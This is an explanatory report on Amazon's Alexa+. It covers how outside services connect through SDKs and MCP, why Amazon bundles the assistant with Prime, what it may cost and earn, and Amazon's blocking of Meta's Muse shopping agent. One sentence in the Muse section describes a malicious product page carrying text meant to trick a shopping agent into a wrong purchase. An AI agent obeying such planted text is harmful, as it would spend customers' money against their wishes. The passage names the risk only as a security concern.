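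Amazon adds safeguards for purchases. Alexa+ itself handles the voice PIN, the choice of card and the final confirmation, so the outside service never asks for them. Amazon apparently uses a PIN because it does not trust voice recognition alone to identify a buyer. When a customer pays from their Amazon wallet, Amazon sends an encrypted token instead of the card number. Each payment request carries a unique key, which the seller must keep for at least 24 hours. If the same request arrives twice, the seller returns the earlier result without charging the customer again.

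### How outside services join

Developers building for Alexa+ describe what their service can do and leave the conversation to Amazon's models, instead of writing sample sentences as they did before. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, explained the change in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), on the blog All Things Distributed. Customers can now ask for Thai food without saying "Alexa, ask" and the name of a skill, and Alexa+ looks for a delivery service that can provide it.

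Amazon calls these new integrations add-ons. At the unveiling, Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, presented three software development kits (SDKs), sets of tools for building them. The first connected a company's APIs, another let Alexa+ use a company's website, and the third connected it to other companies' AI agents. By July 2026 Amazon offered two main routes:

| | Category SDK | MCP Toolkit |
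|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Restaurants, food delivery, home services, local bookings, rides and tickets | Services of many kinds, including those outside the six categories |
| How it connects | Mostly through fixed commands that Amazon defines | Through tools that the company defines |
| Who designs the customer's experience | Amazon | Largely the company, though Amazon handles payment |
| Main advantage | Speed and consistency | Companies can reuse tools built for other AI assistants |

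Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. A company runs an MCP server, which gives Alexa+ a list of the company's tools with a description of each. Alexa+ uses the list to decide when to use each one. The model may pick the wrong tool if two descriptions are similar, so Amazon requires companies to give each tool a distinct purpose and not overstate what it can do.

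The Category SDK gives companies less freedom. Amazon writes the dialogue for booking a restaurant, and every reservation service in that category uses it. A restaurant service must also upload a catalogue of its restaurants for Alexa+ to search. Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK* recommends the fixed commands to companies that need the shortest delay. Of the six categories, only ride booking works through MCP.

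Amazon also released a kit for makers of smart-home devices. *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) gives the example of a customer who says that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but that the label allows only cold water, and Alexa+ picks one of the washing machine's 30 programmes. Bosch, Whirlpool and the robot vacuum maker iRobot were among the first companies to adopt the kit. Canva, Lyft and Priceline were among the companies due to start building with MCP later in the year. All of these routes were still in preview in July 2026, so the announcement describes what Amazon was preparing more than what most customers could use.

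### When a service has no API

Many companies have no API that Alexa+ can use, or have one that covers only part of what their website does. Amazon says it taught Alexa+ to use these companies' websites as a person would. Amazon's example was arranging a home repair through Thumbtack, a marketplace for local tradespeople.

Amazon also sells Nova Act, a model that developers can use to build their own agents for this kind of work. It clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between pages. Amazon designed it to handle drop-down menus, date pickers and pop-up windows, which often cause such software to fail, according to GeekWire. Amazon released it as a research preview in 2025 and made it generally available that December, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon rolls out Nova Act for AI browser agents* (2025) reported.

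Navigating a website is slower than calling an API because the model has to interpret each page before it can act. It also fails more easily. When a booking fails, an API returns a labelled error, while a website may show a message that the model misreads. A redesign can also move the button the model needs.

Alexa+ can carry out requests on only part of the web. TechYes' *Amazon alexa plus ai agent features hands on* describes a reviewer's test in which it depended on partnerships with particular services, at the time Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Uber and Thumbtack. It completed several steps of the reviewer's plans, but its range was too narrow to replace doing the work in person. Amazon has since added many partners, including Expedia, Yelp, Angi and Square. Customers will still have to call restaurants that take bookings only by phone, though Alexa+ may be able to supply the number.

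## Why did Amazon include Alexa+ in Prime?

Amazon's prices suggest that it was more interested in using Alexa+ to sell Prime than in selling it separately. A Prime member is worth more to Amazon than the membership fee because, according to the market research firm CIRP (2026), members shop there more than other customers do. A benefit that attracts or retains members can therefore be worth offering even if almost nobody buys it separately.

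### How bundling works

Bundling means selling several services for one price. It helps the seller when customers value the parts differently. Here are three imaginary customers and the most that each would pay per year:

| | The rest of Prime | Alexa+ | Joins Prime at $139 without Alexa+? | Joins at $139 with Alexa+? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $200 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | $120 | $40 | No | Yes |
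| Chloe | $60 | $50 | No | No |

Adding Alexa+ makes Prime worth $160 to Ben, so he joins and pays $139, even though he would never have paid more than $40 for the assistant alone. If Amazon had sold Alexa+ separately at $40, Ben and Chloe would both have bought it, but those sales would have earned only $80, and Ben would not have joined Prime.

Renewals work the same way. If Ben is already a member and starts ordering less, Alexa+ may be enough to keep him. Amazon could also raise the fee, since he would still pay if it rose to $159.

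A bundle can fail if most members are like Ana. She pays $139 with or without Alexa+, so adding it earns Amazon nothing extra in fees, and if she tries it out of curiosity, Amazon has to pay for the computing power each request uses. Free chatbots are another danger, because Ben might pay $40 for an assistant today, but not if ChatGPT does the same things for free.

### What the stand-alone price does

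In the United States, Amazon charges $139 a year or $14.99 a month for Prime. People aged 18 to 24, college students and recipients of certain government assistance pay about half. The annual price had not changed by 1 October 2026, according to Johnson's *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026). All of these memberships include the full version of Alexa+.

| | Per month | Per year | Saving over Alexa+ alone, per year |
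|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ without Prime | $19.99 | $239.88 | None |
| Prime, paid monthly | $14.99 | $179.88 | $60.00 |
| Prime, paid yearly | $11.58 | $139.00 | $100.88 |
| Prime for young adults and students, paid monthly | $7.49 | $89.88 | $150.00 |
| Prime for young adults and students, paid yearly | $5.75 | $69.00 | $170.88 |
| Prime Access (government assistance) | $6.99 | $83.88 | $156.00 |

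Buying Alexa+ alone costs more than joining Prime, which includes it, even for a single month. After seven months, a subscriber has paid $139.93, more than the price of a full year of Prime, without getting free delivery, films or music. The only likely buyers are people who object to joining Prime or haven't compared the prices. The separate plan can still be useful to Amazon because it puts a price on Alexa+, which is how GeekWire saw it.

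The $20 monthly price of Alexa+ was ordinary for a chatbot. When Amazon announced it in February 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Anthropic's Claude Pro each cost $20 a month, and Google charged $19.99 for Gemini Advanced. Unlike those companies, Amazon didn't have to persuade people to pay that much for an assistant, because Prime included it. Since so few customers have to pay the $20, the price is weak evidence that Amazon was confident in the new Alexa, though Goldman read it that way.

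The separate plan also makes leaving Prime more expensive. A member who cancels saves $139 a year but would then pay $239.88 a year to keep Alexa+ on a speaker. MarketBeat, an investment site, argued that people who use Alexa+ every day to draft emails, summarise documents and organise their schedules would find it psychologically and financially hard to give up Prime.

This argument is weakest for the tasks MarketBeat chose, because someone who cancels Prime can still type to the free version of Alexa+ on its website, up to Amazon's undisclosed limit, or draft the email in another chatbot. It is stronger for a household that has set up voice profiles, a shared calendar and spoken control of its lights, because cancelling would return its Echo speakers to the original Alexa. Since August, though, that household would keep some voice features if it owned a compatible Fire TV.

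### How many people the bundle can reach

Amazon started with a large number of Alexa devices already in use, though nobody outside the company knows exactly how many. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025) reported 600 million Alexa devices, but that is Amazon's count of devices sold. Many homes have bought several, and some of the devices no longer work or are too old for Alexa+, so far fewer than 600 million households could use Alexa+ on a speaker.

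Membership figures also don't all measure the same thing. Amazon said in April 2021 that Prime had more than 200 million subscribers worldwide, according to WRVO's *Amazon raises price of annual Prime membership to $139* (2022). In June 2025, JPMorgan projected roughly 350 million worldwide for that year, as *JPM flags $3bn Amazon boost from Prime repricing, reiterates Best Idea status* (2025) reported. CIRP estimated 201 million in the United States alone in the last quarter of 2025, but it counts individuals who use a membership, so a couple who share one count as two.

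JPMorgan's report allows a rough check on CIRP's number. The bank estimated that raising the American fee by $20 would bring in about $3 billion a year, which implies about 150 million paid memberships. This is approximate, since some members pay monthly or get a discount, but it fits with 201 million people sharing a smaller number of memberships.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
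|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa devices sold worldwide | 600 million | February 2025 | Amazon, via Retail TouchPoints |
| People who had joined Alexa+ early access | "Tens of millions" | February 2026 | Amazon |
| Prime subscribers worldwide | Over 200 million | April 2021 | Amazon, via WRVO |
| Prime members worldwide | About 350 million (projection) | 2025 | JPMorgan |
| Individuals using Prime in the US | 201 million (estimate) | Last quarter of 2025 | CIRP |

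CIRP's estimate of US Prime membership grew by about 4% in a year and hardly at all in the latest quarter. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so there aren't many left to recruit. Alexa+ therefore probably matters less for attracting new US members than for keeping existing ones, getting them to shop more or making a higher fee acceptable.

Many of those members had not tried Alexa+ when it launched. "Tens of millions" means fewer than 100 million, which is less than half of CIRP's 201 million, and early access was also open to people without Prime. One person's sign-up can cover a whole household, so more people had probably spoken to Alexa+ than had signed up for it. But members without an Echo or another compatible device could use it only in the app and on the website, where it competes with many other chatbots.

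Amazon's share of the smart-speaker market is harder to measure. Apple does not report HomePod sales separately, and neither Amazon nor Google regularly publishes comparable sales figures. Estimates also depend on the method. A count of speakers sold in one quarter favours companies that have just released a new model or cut prices, while a survey of speakers in use favours companies that sold many of them years ago. Surveys also count a home with both an Echo and a Google speaker as a user of each, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The best evidence that Amazon reached a mass market comes from its leaked documents from 2021, which reported that a quarter of American households had an Alexa device.

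### Amazon's own reasons

Amazon presents Alexa+ to customers as another reason Prime is good value. In its launch announcement, Amazon wrote that Prime "bundles savings, convenience, and entertainment into a single membership" and that Alexa+ helps members get the most out of other benefits, such as Amazon Photos, Prime Video and Amazon Music.

Including Alexa+ in Prime can lead members to use their other benefits. Members often forget some of the services they pay for. If a member asks a speaker for a film and Alexa+ starts one on Prime Video, they use a service they were already paying for and have another reason to renew. A subscription to an independent chatbot doesn't encourage people to use Amazon's services in this way.

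Building this kind of assistant also required Amazon's divisions to cooperate. Panos Panay, the head of devices and services, emphasised that cooperation in an interview with Patel (2025), *Amazon’s Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa’s AI overhaul*. Former employees had said that during the rebuild each division instead tuned the shared model for its own purposes.

Amazon talks to investors about growth. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, published on 30 July, it credited Alexa with "meaningful momentum for the business" and cited Prime sign-ups as an example (Amazon, 2026). Brian Olsavsky, the finance chief, called Prime "a key pillar of our business" on the earnings call, according to CX Dive. The two explanations are compatible, since customers are likely to buy a membership they consider good value.

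But Amazon has also reduced other Prime benefits. On 29 January 2024, it began showing advertisements on Prime Video to members who did not pay another $2.99 a month. On 10 April 2026, about two months after Alexa+ became a Prime benefit, Amazon relaunched the add-on as Prime Video Ultra, at $4.99 a month or $45.99 a year, and moved 4K picture quality from the ordinary membership to the add-on. Johnson compared the changes to shrinkflation, in which a chocolate bar gets smaller while its price stays the same.

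A Prime member who cares about films and never talks to a smart speaker got less for $139 in 2026 than in 2023, because 4K and ad-free viewing had become paid extras. Adding them brings the total to $184.99 a year. Amazon may charge separately for features it knows members will pay for and include Alexa+ because its value to them is still unproven. It may also want as many people as possible to try Alexa+, which a separate charge would prevent.

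### Does Alexa+ bring people into Prime?

The best evidence that the bundle works is one sentence in Amazon's July results. Amazon reported that Americans who had tried Alexa+ were joining Prime at a rate nearly 25% higher. It did not specify the comparison group, which was presumably customers who had not tried the assistant. It also did not give the underlying rates, so the difference could be, for example, between 4% and about 5%, or between 0.4% and about 0.5%.

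CX Dive concluded that Alexa+ contributed to Prime's growth, but the figure doesn't establish that. Many non-members who try the assistant own an Echo, have an Amazon account and like new gadgets, so they might have joined Prime at a higher rate than other people anyway. Someone already thinking of joining may also try the free chat first to see what the membership includes.

Alexa+ probably did lead some people to join Prime. When the free trial ended in February, testers without Prime had to join, pay for the separate plan or go back to the original Alexa on their speakers. Those who liked the new assistant had an obvious reason to choose Prime. But the end of the trial would have produced a one-time burst of sign-ups, and Amazon did not say which months its figure covers.

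Amazon should be able to measure reliably how Alexa+ affects Prime sign-ups because it sent early-access invitations in waves. It could compare people who had been invited with those still on the same waiting list. Both groups would be equally keen, so any difference in sign-ups would be much easier to attribute to Alexa+. The July results don't include this comparison.

They also don't cover renewals, which matter more than new sign-ups in a country where most adults already use Prime. The 25% figure is about people joining, so it leaves out everyone who was a member before trying Alexa+. To show that Alexa+ keeps members, Amazon would have to report how many Alexa+ users cancel Prime, compared with similar members who don't use the assistant.

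Olsavsky reported that Prime membership grew by double digits in the second quarter, compared with a year earlier. This figure isn't directly comparable with CIRP's 4%, because the two cover different periods and Olsavsky's may be worldwide. Factors other than Alexa+ could also explain the growth. Amazon delivered over 40% more items to Prime members on the same day or overnight in the first half of the year. Walmart+, a rival membership that does not include Alexa+, also grew by double digits that quarter.

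The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big sale for members, probably helped as well. Amazon's third-quarter forecast implies that the sale fell in the second quarter in 2026, after falling in the third in 2025. Only members get the deals, so comparing the two second quarters would include the people who joined for the sale in 2026 but not those who joined for it in 2025.

### What a free benefit hides

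Because Prime members get Alexa+ at no extra charge, Amazon learns little about how much they would pay for it. A member who asks it for recipes every evening might still refuse to pay $2 a month. Low sales of the separate $19.99 plan would not show that people dislike Alexa+ either, since Prime is the better deal.

The automatic upgrades make usage harder to interpret, because a member whose Echo was upgraded may still use it only to set timers. Prime might even become less valuable to that member if the new assistant is slower or wordier than the old one.

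Estimates of Prime's total value do not show what it is worth to a typical member. JPMorgan valued its benefits at about $1,430 a year in 2025, roughly ten times the fee, but few members use all of them, and fewer would buy each one at full price. Counting Alexa+ at its list price would add $239.88 a year to such an estimate, even for members who never use it.

### Room for a higher fee

Alexa+ could also help Amazon justify charging more for Prime. The annual American fee rose from $79 to $99 in 2014, to $119 in 2018 and to $139 in 2022. WRVO reported that Amazon attributed the 2022 increase partly to "the continued expansion of Prime member benefits", along with higher wages and transport costs. If Amazon raises the fee again, it could cite Alexa+, which has a list price of $240 a year, as another added benefit.

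Many analysts expected Amazon to raise the Prime fee in 2026. JPMorgan had forecast a $20 increase, in line with Amazon's pattern of raising the fee every four years, and MarketBeat repeated rumours of a $159 fee, with Alexa+ as the justification. By the end of September, Amazon had not announced a US increase and JPMorgan had moved its forecast to 2027, according to *Is an Amazon Prime Price Hike Coming?* (Johnson, 2026).

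Amazon did raise Prime prices in other countries. In September it told members in Mexico that the monthly fee would go up by about 30%, from 99 to 129 pesos, and the annual fee by about 5%. The Mexican fee had not changed since 2016, so it would probably have gone up even without a new assistant. In Australia, where Alexa+ had already launched, the annual fee rose from A$79 to A$99 and the price of monthly plans rose by 30%, according to Information Age's *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99* (2026).

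If Amazon raised the price of Prime by $20 to $159 a year, it would still cost $80.88 a year less than Alexa+ alone, so people who wanted the assistant would still have a reason to join Prime. JPMorgan expected few members to leave over a $20 increase, because few left after the 2022 increase. But Alexa+ did not exist in 2022, so if few members leave after the next increase, Amazon will learn little about how much they value the assistant. It would learn more by offering some members a cheaper Prime without Alexa+ and counting how many chose it.

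## Does Alexa+ make money for Amazon?

Amazon does not publish a profit or loss for Alexa+, so nobody outside the company can say for certain whether it makes money. The answer depends mostly on how much the language models cost to run and how much more customers spend because of them, and Amazon doesn't report either amount separately. The original Alexa gives some reason for doubt, since Amazon lost billions of dollars on it even though people used it every day.

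### Cheap speakers and later sales

Amazon generally sold Echo speakers at or below the cost of making them and planned to earn the money back through later sales. "We don't have to make money when we sell you the device," David Limp, then head of devices, told the Wall Street Journal in 2019.

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal's Dana Mattioli reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, according to internal documents. The losses included over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019. Mattioli could not determine the losses for earlier or later years. Kanebridge News also ran the investigation, as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*.

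The $25 billion loss covers the whole devices business, including Kindles, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, not just Alexa. Mattioli described the Kindle and Ring as profitable. If they made money in those years, the other devices together lost more than $25 billion. McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) repeated a claim by employees that Alexa alone could lose $10 billion in 2022. That claim is weaker evidence than the documents because it was a forecast and was well above what the whole devices business had lost in 2018 or 2019.

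Managers defended the spending with an internal measure called downstream impact, which estimated how much customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying a product. A team of economists developed it in 2011. It worked well for the Kindle, since people who buy an e-reader usually buy e-books for it, but badly for the Echo, because alarms and weather reports earned Amazon nothing. Former members of the Alexa shopping team told Mattioli that voice orders did not bring in meaningful revenue. Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought.

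The measure also made it easy to exaggerate. The devices team used the top of the estimated range when asking senior managers for money. Two teams could also count the same income. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could claim part of the membership fee. If each claimed $100 of a $139 fee, Amazon's internal figures would show $200 of benefit from $139 of income. Some of those customers would have joined Prime without buying either device.

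Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show how a product would make a profit without counting downstream impact. Amazon closed several products, including a video-calling device called Glow, and cut jobs in the devices business. It also set up a team to create a version of Alexa that people would pay for.

Because Amazon then included Alexa+ in Prime, the business case again depends on what people spend elsewhere at Amazon. Jassy still faces the problem of measuring that spending, although Alexa+ can do much more than the original Alexa to encourage it.

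### What the accounts combine

Amazon reports profit for three segments: North America, International and Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Alexa has no segment of its own. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $28.1 billion in operating income, the profit from its ordinary business before tax and investment gains. That was 13.9% of sales, the company's highest operating margin ever.

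| Segment, third quarter of 2026 | Sales | Operating income |
|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| International | $43.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion |

An outsider could not tell from these totals whether Alexa+ had earned or lost $200 million in those three months. Net income is even less useful. It reached $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but Amazon had recorded $53.4 billion in other pre-tax income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. Alexa+ uses Anthropic's Claude, but a rise in the value of Amazon's stake does not mean that the assistant is profitable.

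Amazon's revenue categories are also broad. TheWrap's *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3* reported that subscription services brought in $12.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That category includes Prime fees, other subscriptions such as those for video, and presumably the separate Alexa+ plan. If a million people bought the plan at $19.99 a month, they would pay about $60 million a quarter, or about half a percent of that total.

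Fewer than a million people will probably buy Alexa+ separately, since Prime is cheaper. Prime fees are more likely to bring in income, though Amazon's July figure covered only new sign-ups, not renewals. A member who stays because of Alexa+ pays $139 a year, but Amazon keeps only part of that as profit because it also has to deliver the member's parcels and pay for films.

### Shopping, and a second assistant called Alexa

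Most of the impressive numbers that Amazon publishes under the Alexa name come from Alexa for Shopping. Amazon introduced it in May 2026 as the successor to its Rufus chatbot. Customers can type a question into the ordinary search bar in the Amazon app or on the website. They can ask it to compare coffee machines, show a year of price history or buy an item once its price falls to a chosen level. It is free and doesn't require Prime or an Echo. If a customer asks it to play music or turn on a lamp, it passes the request to Alexa+.

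| Reported | Users | Interactions, compared with a year earlier | Effect on buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as Rufus | 250 million so far that year | Up 210% | Users 60% more likely to complete a purchase |
| July 2026 | Over 350 million in 12 months | More than five times as many | US users spend over 40% more per order |
| October 2026 | Over 400 million in 12 months | Up 570% | US users spend 50% more per order |

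The October 2026 figures come from *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). They don't measure how many people use Alexa+. The 400 million users may include people who once asked the search bar where their parcel was but have never spoken to an Echo.

They also do not show that the assistant makes people spend more. A customer choosing a television has more reason to ask for advice than one reordering toothpaste, so users of the assistant may place bigger orders because of what they are buying. Bigger orders also don't necessarily mean more total spending. A customer who replaces two $30 orders with one $60 order spends twice as much per order but the same in total. To measure the effect properly, Amazon could withhold the assistant from a random group of customers and compare their total spending with everyone else's.

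Amazon's only dollar estimate, from late October 2025, was that Rufus would generate an extra $10 billion in annualised sales (Fortune, 2025). At an assumed profit margin of 10%, those sales would earn Amazon $1 billion a year. But Amazon's estimate predates Alexa for Shopping and did not cover speakers.

Alexa+ can still contribute to these sales. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent discusses a science fair project with Alexa on an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent opens the Amazon app, and Alexa for Shopping suggests the supplies. The Echo team and the shopping team could both claim the sale, but the parent might have bought the same supplies without either assistant. Amazon's downstream impact metric had the same double-counting problem, which gets harder to solve as the two assistants share more information.

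Customers can also buy directly through Alexa+. Since May, they have been able to browse Amazon's entire store on an Echo Show by voice or touch. This makes it easier to shop on an Echo for products such as shoes, which are hard to choose from a spoken description. Amazon did not report the number or value of these orders in its July results.

### Advertising in conversations and on screens

Advertising is attractive because Amazon already has a huge ad business. Advertisers spent $19.64 billion with Amazon in the third quarter of 2026 and $78 billion over twelve months, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon doesn't divide this total among its store, Prime Video and other companies' websites, so nobody can tell from it how much Alexa+ earns.

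Growth had slowed to 11%, from 26% in the previous quarter. Amazon attributed this mainly to Prime Day moving into the second quarter, and expected growth in the high teens in the fourth quarter. The slowdown is therefore not evidence for or against Alexa+.

Jassy told analysts in July 2025 that advertising could eventually play a part in longer conversations with Alexa+, both to help people discover products and to bring in revenue. Amazon's experience with the original Alexa suggests that this will be difficult. Mattioli reported that the company limited spoken advertisements because they bothered people. Someone who asks for the weather can't skip a spoken advertisement the way they can skip a banner on a web page.

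An assistant could instead mention a sponsored product when somebody asks for a recommendation. This would be less disruptive and probably worth more to an advertiser, because a speaker can recommend only a few products before the listener loses track. But it could make the advice less trustworthy. If a parent asks for the best pushchair and hears one name, they need to know whether the manufacturer paid for it. Amazon would have to label the advertisement aloud, which would make the answer longer.

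Screens are easier. A smart display can show an advertisement while nobody is talking to it, and Amazon already sells advertising on Fire TV. This may help explain why the company made Alexa+ free on Fire TV in August. If the assistant helps viewers find something to watch, they may spend more time on a device that shows advertisements. The new 16-inch Echo Show, which includes Fire TV, could earn money in the same way. (Advertisers might also pay more if Amazon used what people say to Alexa+ to choose the advertisements.)

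### Partner fees and new devices

When Alexa+ books a table, orders a car or finds a plumber, it brings a customer to another company. Amazon could charge that company a fee, as travel websites charge hotels, but it reported no income from such fees in its July results. The fees could be useful, but only if customers booked often. If Amazon earned $1 from each booking, again an assumed figure, a household would have to make two a month to bring in $24 a year. Charging more could put restaurants off, especially those that already pay a reservation service.

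Hardware is the only source of income that doesn't depend on what customers do after buying it. The new Echo Dot costs $99.99, about twice the list price of the 2022 model. Its extra features probably make it more expensive to build, but the higher price suggests that Amazon is less willing to sell speakers so cheaply. The Alexa Tablets that Keith announced come with Prime Video, Kindle, Audible and Amazon Music built in, and Amazon can use each of these to sell more to customers after the purchase.

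A high price would also mean fewer people buy an Echo and use Alexa+ on one. Amazon often discounts its devices, and its profit on each sale can't be inferred from list prices. Component costs may be rising too. Every smart speaker contains memory, and in July Jassy cited expensive memory chips as the main reason Amazon had increased its planned capital spending.

### Why Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents

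The value of Amazon's own assistants also depends on whether people can shop on Amazon with another company's assistant. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent that can shop for its users. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the agent entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Meta refused, and customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon began to see an automatic message calling the agent unauthorised, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026).

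Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, which are reasonable concerns. An agent working in a customer's account may be able to see past orders and home addresses and spend money, and Amazon has little control over how another company handles that access. A malicious product page could contain text meant to trick the agent into buying the wrong thing. When an order goes wrong, the customer is likely to complain to Amazon first.

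On the third-quarter earnings call, Jassy said few people shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going straight to a shop. He expects Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent people use on Amazon because it already has their purchase history, address and payment details.

Meta has a clear interest in access to Amazon because it says shopping is already the most common use of Muse. An agent that cannot buy from Amazon is much less useful to an American shopper. Perplexity, an AI search company that Amazon sued in November 2025 over a similar agent, argued against blocking such agents in general. It said that people should be free to choose software to shop for them, just as they could ask another person, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing them advertisements.

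Jassy's claim that few people use outside agents can be true even if shopping is Muse's top use, because Muse is new. But his complaint about the quality of these agents is partly circular, because Amazon denies Muse access to its store. Amazon also has detailed information about its customers and products, so its own assistant works better there.

Advertising is the main reason to doubt that Amazon is acting only for its customers' safety. If a customer asks an agent for the cheapest well-reviewed phone charger, the agent can read a hundred listings, ignore the sponsored ones and place the order. Amazon still makes the sale, but the customer never sees the advertisements, and sellers would eventually pay less for them. With $78 billion a year at stake, Amazon would have a strong reason to block such agents even if they were safe. Jassy denied that outside agents had caused the slowdown in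 advertising, and his denial is plausible because few customers use them.

Amazon's own products also weaken its position. Its Buy for Me feature places orders on other retailers' websites using the customer's address and card, and Alexa+ can use websites that have no API. Amazon could answer that it does this openly and only for eligible products. The disagreement would then be more about who sets the terms for AI agents that shop than about whether they should shop at all.

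The block may not be permanent. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, but Jassy said in October that the company expected to work with general-purpose agents. Amazon may be keeping these agents out until their developers accept its conditions, which could include sharing data or paying a fee.

The dispute suggests that Alexa+ could benefit Amazon in a way that no sales figure would show. If people get used to asking ChatGPT or Muse what to buy, the companies that run them can send shoppers to other stores or charge Amazon for referrals. Amazon might therefore run Alexa+ at a loss to keep customers from relying on a competitor. This is a sensible reason to spend money, but managers could also use it to excuse almost any loss.

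### What the language models cost

The original Alexa could set a timer with very little computing. Alexa+ may have to run a language model several times for one request, and Amazon pays for the computing each time. Prime members pay the same fee however much they use it. Amazon reports that people are talking to Alexa two to three times more, which probably increases the company's costs.

Amazon's company-wide spending gives a sense of scale but doesn't show how much it spends on Alexa+. Amazon expected $220 billion in capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after buying property and equipment, was negative $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September. Much of the new equipment serves AWS customers,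 including Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be wrong to attribute more than a small part of this spending to Alexa+.

Alexa+ is not free to run even though Amazon owns the equipment. Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand. Amazon can't rent a chip to a cloud customer while that chip is running Alexa+, so the cost of Alexa+ includes the rent Amazon gives up.

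An example with assumed numbers, not Amazon's figures, shows how much Alexa+ might have to earn. If a household makes 20 requests a day, or 600 a month, and each costs Amazon a third of a cent on average, the assistant costs $2 a month, or $24 a year. If Amazon keeps 10 cents of profit from every extra dollar the household spends in its store, the household has to spend $240 more a year than it would have without Alexa+ to cover that cost.

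Extra sales of $240 a year come to $20 a month per household, perhaps one extra order. Only purchases the household would not otherwise have made from Amazon count, so dog food it would have ordered on a phone anyway adds nothing. If three quarters of what it buys through Alexa+ replaces other Amazon orders, it must spend $960 a year through the assistant to produce $240 in extra sales.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

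| Running cost per household | Extra purchases needed per year at a 5% margin | At a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 a month | $120 | $60 |
| $2 a month | $480 | $240 |
| $6 a month | $1,440 | $720 |

Amazon's North America segment had an operating margin of about 7.7% in the third quarter. At that margin, if Alexa+ costs Amazon $2 a month for a household, the household would need to buy about $310 more from Amazon each year to cover the cost. But the margin also reflects advertising and subscriptions, so it is only a rough guide to the profit on extra purchases.

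Other income would reduce the extra purchases Amazon needs from each household. At a 10% margin, $1 a month in advertising profit from the household's Echo Show would cut them from $240 to $120. Prime could help more. If Amazon makes $70 a year in profit from a membership, about half the fee, Alexa+ would cover the full $24 per household by keeping just over one in three households from cancelling. It almost certainly doesn't keep that many, since most members had Prime long before Alexa+ existed, but even one in ten would cover $7 of the $24.

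Amazon can easily afford to wait for Alexa+ to make money. If 50 million households each cost Amazon $24 a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or about 1% of its annualized third-quarter operating income. The devices business lost far more from 2017 to 2021, an average of $5 billion a year.

Amazon's cost per household could rise or fall. Models of the same quality have been getting cheaper, and Amazon has cut costs by reusing parts of prompts and sending simple requests to small models. But it also wants Alexa+ to do longer jobs, such as watching for concert tickets or arranging a repair through a website, and one such job can use as much computing as many requests to turn on a light.

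## How does Google's Gemini for Home compete with Alexa+?

Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant on smart speakers and displays. Google also uses the name for AI features in its cameras, its doorbells and the Google Home app, where people manage their devices. Google offers the basic voice assistant free on compatible speakers but charges for open-ended conversation and camera search, while Amazon includes all of Alexa+ in Prime. Alexa+ left early access in the United States in February 2026, but Gemini for Home was still in early access in December.

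### Requests and conversations

An ordinary request still starts with "Hey Google", but people can now put more into one sentence. *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) describes a user who asks Gemini to turn the coffee maker off, then changes this to on in the same request. Another user asks what the weather will be like for their team's next baseball game, so Gemini has to find out when and where the game is before it can look up the forecast.

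For a longer conversation, the user says "Hey Google, let's chat" to open Gemini Live. The speaker then keeps listening, so the user can interrupt or change the subject without repeating "Hey Google". In one of Google's examples, someone lists spinach, eggs, feta and bread, asks what they can make, and then asks for a version their children will eat.

At first, Gemini Live could not do some things that ordinary requests could, so someone discussing a recipe had to end the chat to set a timer. Google began adding timers, reminders and smart-home control to these conversations in late November 2026, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026). Alexa+ has no separate mode for chatting, so its users never had this problem.

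Google also offers a middle option, Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after each answer. It resembles Alexa+'s Follow-Up Mode, which Amazon turns on when a customer upgrades. Google leaves Continued Conversation off until someone enables it in the app.

Google (2026) announced in its release notes on 5 May that Gemini for Home had moved to Gemini 3.1, then Google's most advanced model. According to the notes, the software has used manufacturers' descriptions of devices since March to identify which ones are lights. The command "turn on the lights" therefore also turns on a lamp that its owner has named "Table Glow".

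Like Amazon, Google had to balance speed against thinking time. In April it gave Gemini more "thinking capabilities" for notes and lists, where a short delay does little harm, and cut up to 1.5 seconds from the response time for commands to lights and plugs. As of December 2025, Amazon's engineers had turned off step-by-step reasoning for customers altogether.

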